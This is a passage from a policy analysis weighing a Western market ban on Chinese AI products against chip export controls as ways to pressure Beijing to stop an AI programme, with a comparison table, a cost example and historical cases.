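Companies that sell abroad might then press Beijing to protect their access. Companies have had some success with such requests before. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, and Beijing approved some purchases after first blocking them. But those companies wanted help building better AI, while exporters would be asking Beijing to stop building it. The party has also overruled large companies at great cost to their shareholders. It halted the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, in 2020, and Didi, a ride-hailing company, left the New York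 Stock Exchange in 2022 after a Chinese investigation. Lobbying could influence a decision that Beijing found difficult, but it probably couldn't reverse a settled one.

The coalition's size is the strongest support for the argument. According to Goujon and colleagues, no single Western market can match China's scale, but pooled allied demand can. Their G7+ group consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU and six others, including South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. A market of that size could support rival suppliers, and losing access to it could leave Chinese exporters with few rich customers.

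However, Goujon and colleagues make this case for competing with China, and they don't claim that it would make China stop an AI programme. They find that the allied group dominates chips, cloud computing and applications, China dominates raw materials and connected devices such as drones and phones, and the two sides are about level in AI models. Closing the market for devices would hurt China most, but the coalition depends most on Chinese suppliers for devices and materials, so it could gain leverage there only after several years of investment in other sources. Meanwhile China would be working on its own weaknesses, and the Rhodium Group report describes it as the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency.

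Offering access as a reward might work better than threatening to remove it. A coalition could promise China lower tariffs, an open market for its cars and permitted AI, and a reliable supply of chips for approved uses. Because demand in China is weak, this could be worth far more to Beijing than the AI sales in the table above, and Beijing could present it as a trade agreement instead of a surrender. The Busan deal shows that Beijing bargains over access.

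In Busan, though, Beijing only suspended controls it had announced three weeks earlier, and it gave up no technology. The American side of the bargain also looks unreliable after November's chip rule, which China's foreign ministry said "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Washington might reply that China had been slow to deliver magnets. Either way, Beijing would want much of the reward before it stopped, while the coalition would want it to stop first.

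### Adding chip controls

Market exclusion would be most effective alongside restrictions on chips. The two measures affect a Chinese programme in different ways.

| | Ban on AI products | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| What China loses | About $3bn of sales a year | Up to about 40% of the advanced computing forecast for the end of 2027, if Washington stopped all overseas rental and smuggling |
| Who feels it | Developers with Western customers | Every developer that is short of computing |
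| How fast | Slowly, while developers have cash | Quickly for rented chips; slowly for chips already in China |
| How China can adapt | Other customers, state money | Chinese chips, more efficient training |
| Who pays in the West | Users of cheap Chinese models | Chipmakers and owners of data centres |

The 40% combines the Institute for Progress forecast for overseas rental with its estimate that smuggling would provide another 7%. Actual losses will depend on enforcement. Investors reacted to November's rule. The day after the announcement, MiniMax's shares fell by as much as 6.5% and Z.ai's by 6.8%, while those of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, The Business Times reports.

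A market ban and chip controls reinforce each other because the ban reduces a developer's budget and the controls raise the price of computing. Suppose a developer spends $100m a year on computing. If chip controls raise the price by half, it can buy only 67% as much as before. If a ban also cuts its budget by 15%, it can buy 57%, so most of the reduction comes from the chip controls.

A state fund could immediately replace the lost $15m, but it could not buy chips that nobody was willing to sell. Chip controls also work without changing Beijing's mind. If the state is prepared to replace the lost revenue, market exclusion works only if it changes Beijing's mind.

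Together the measures might also make Beijing more determined. The Hindustan Times, citing Fortune, lists earlier cases in which China built what others had denied it: nuclear weapons after Soviet experts left, the BeiDou satellite system after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, and its own space station after American law kept it out of the international one. Exclusion doesn't always produce a substitute, and China's C919 airliner still flies with Western engines after decades of effort to build its own. But Beijing kept trying in all of these cases. None of them, however, involved foreign customers it risked losing. Premier Li Qiang already speaks of a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Officials who expect exclusion whatever China does have little reason to stop a programme to avoid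 it.
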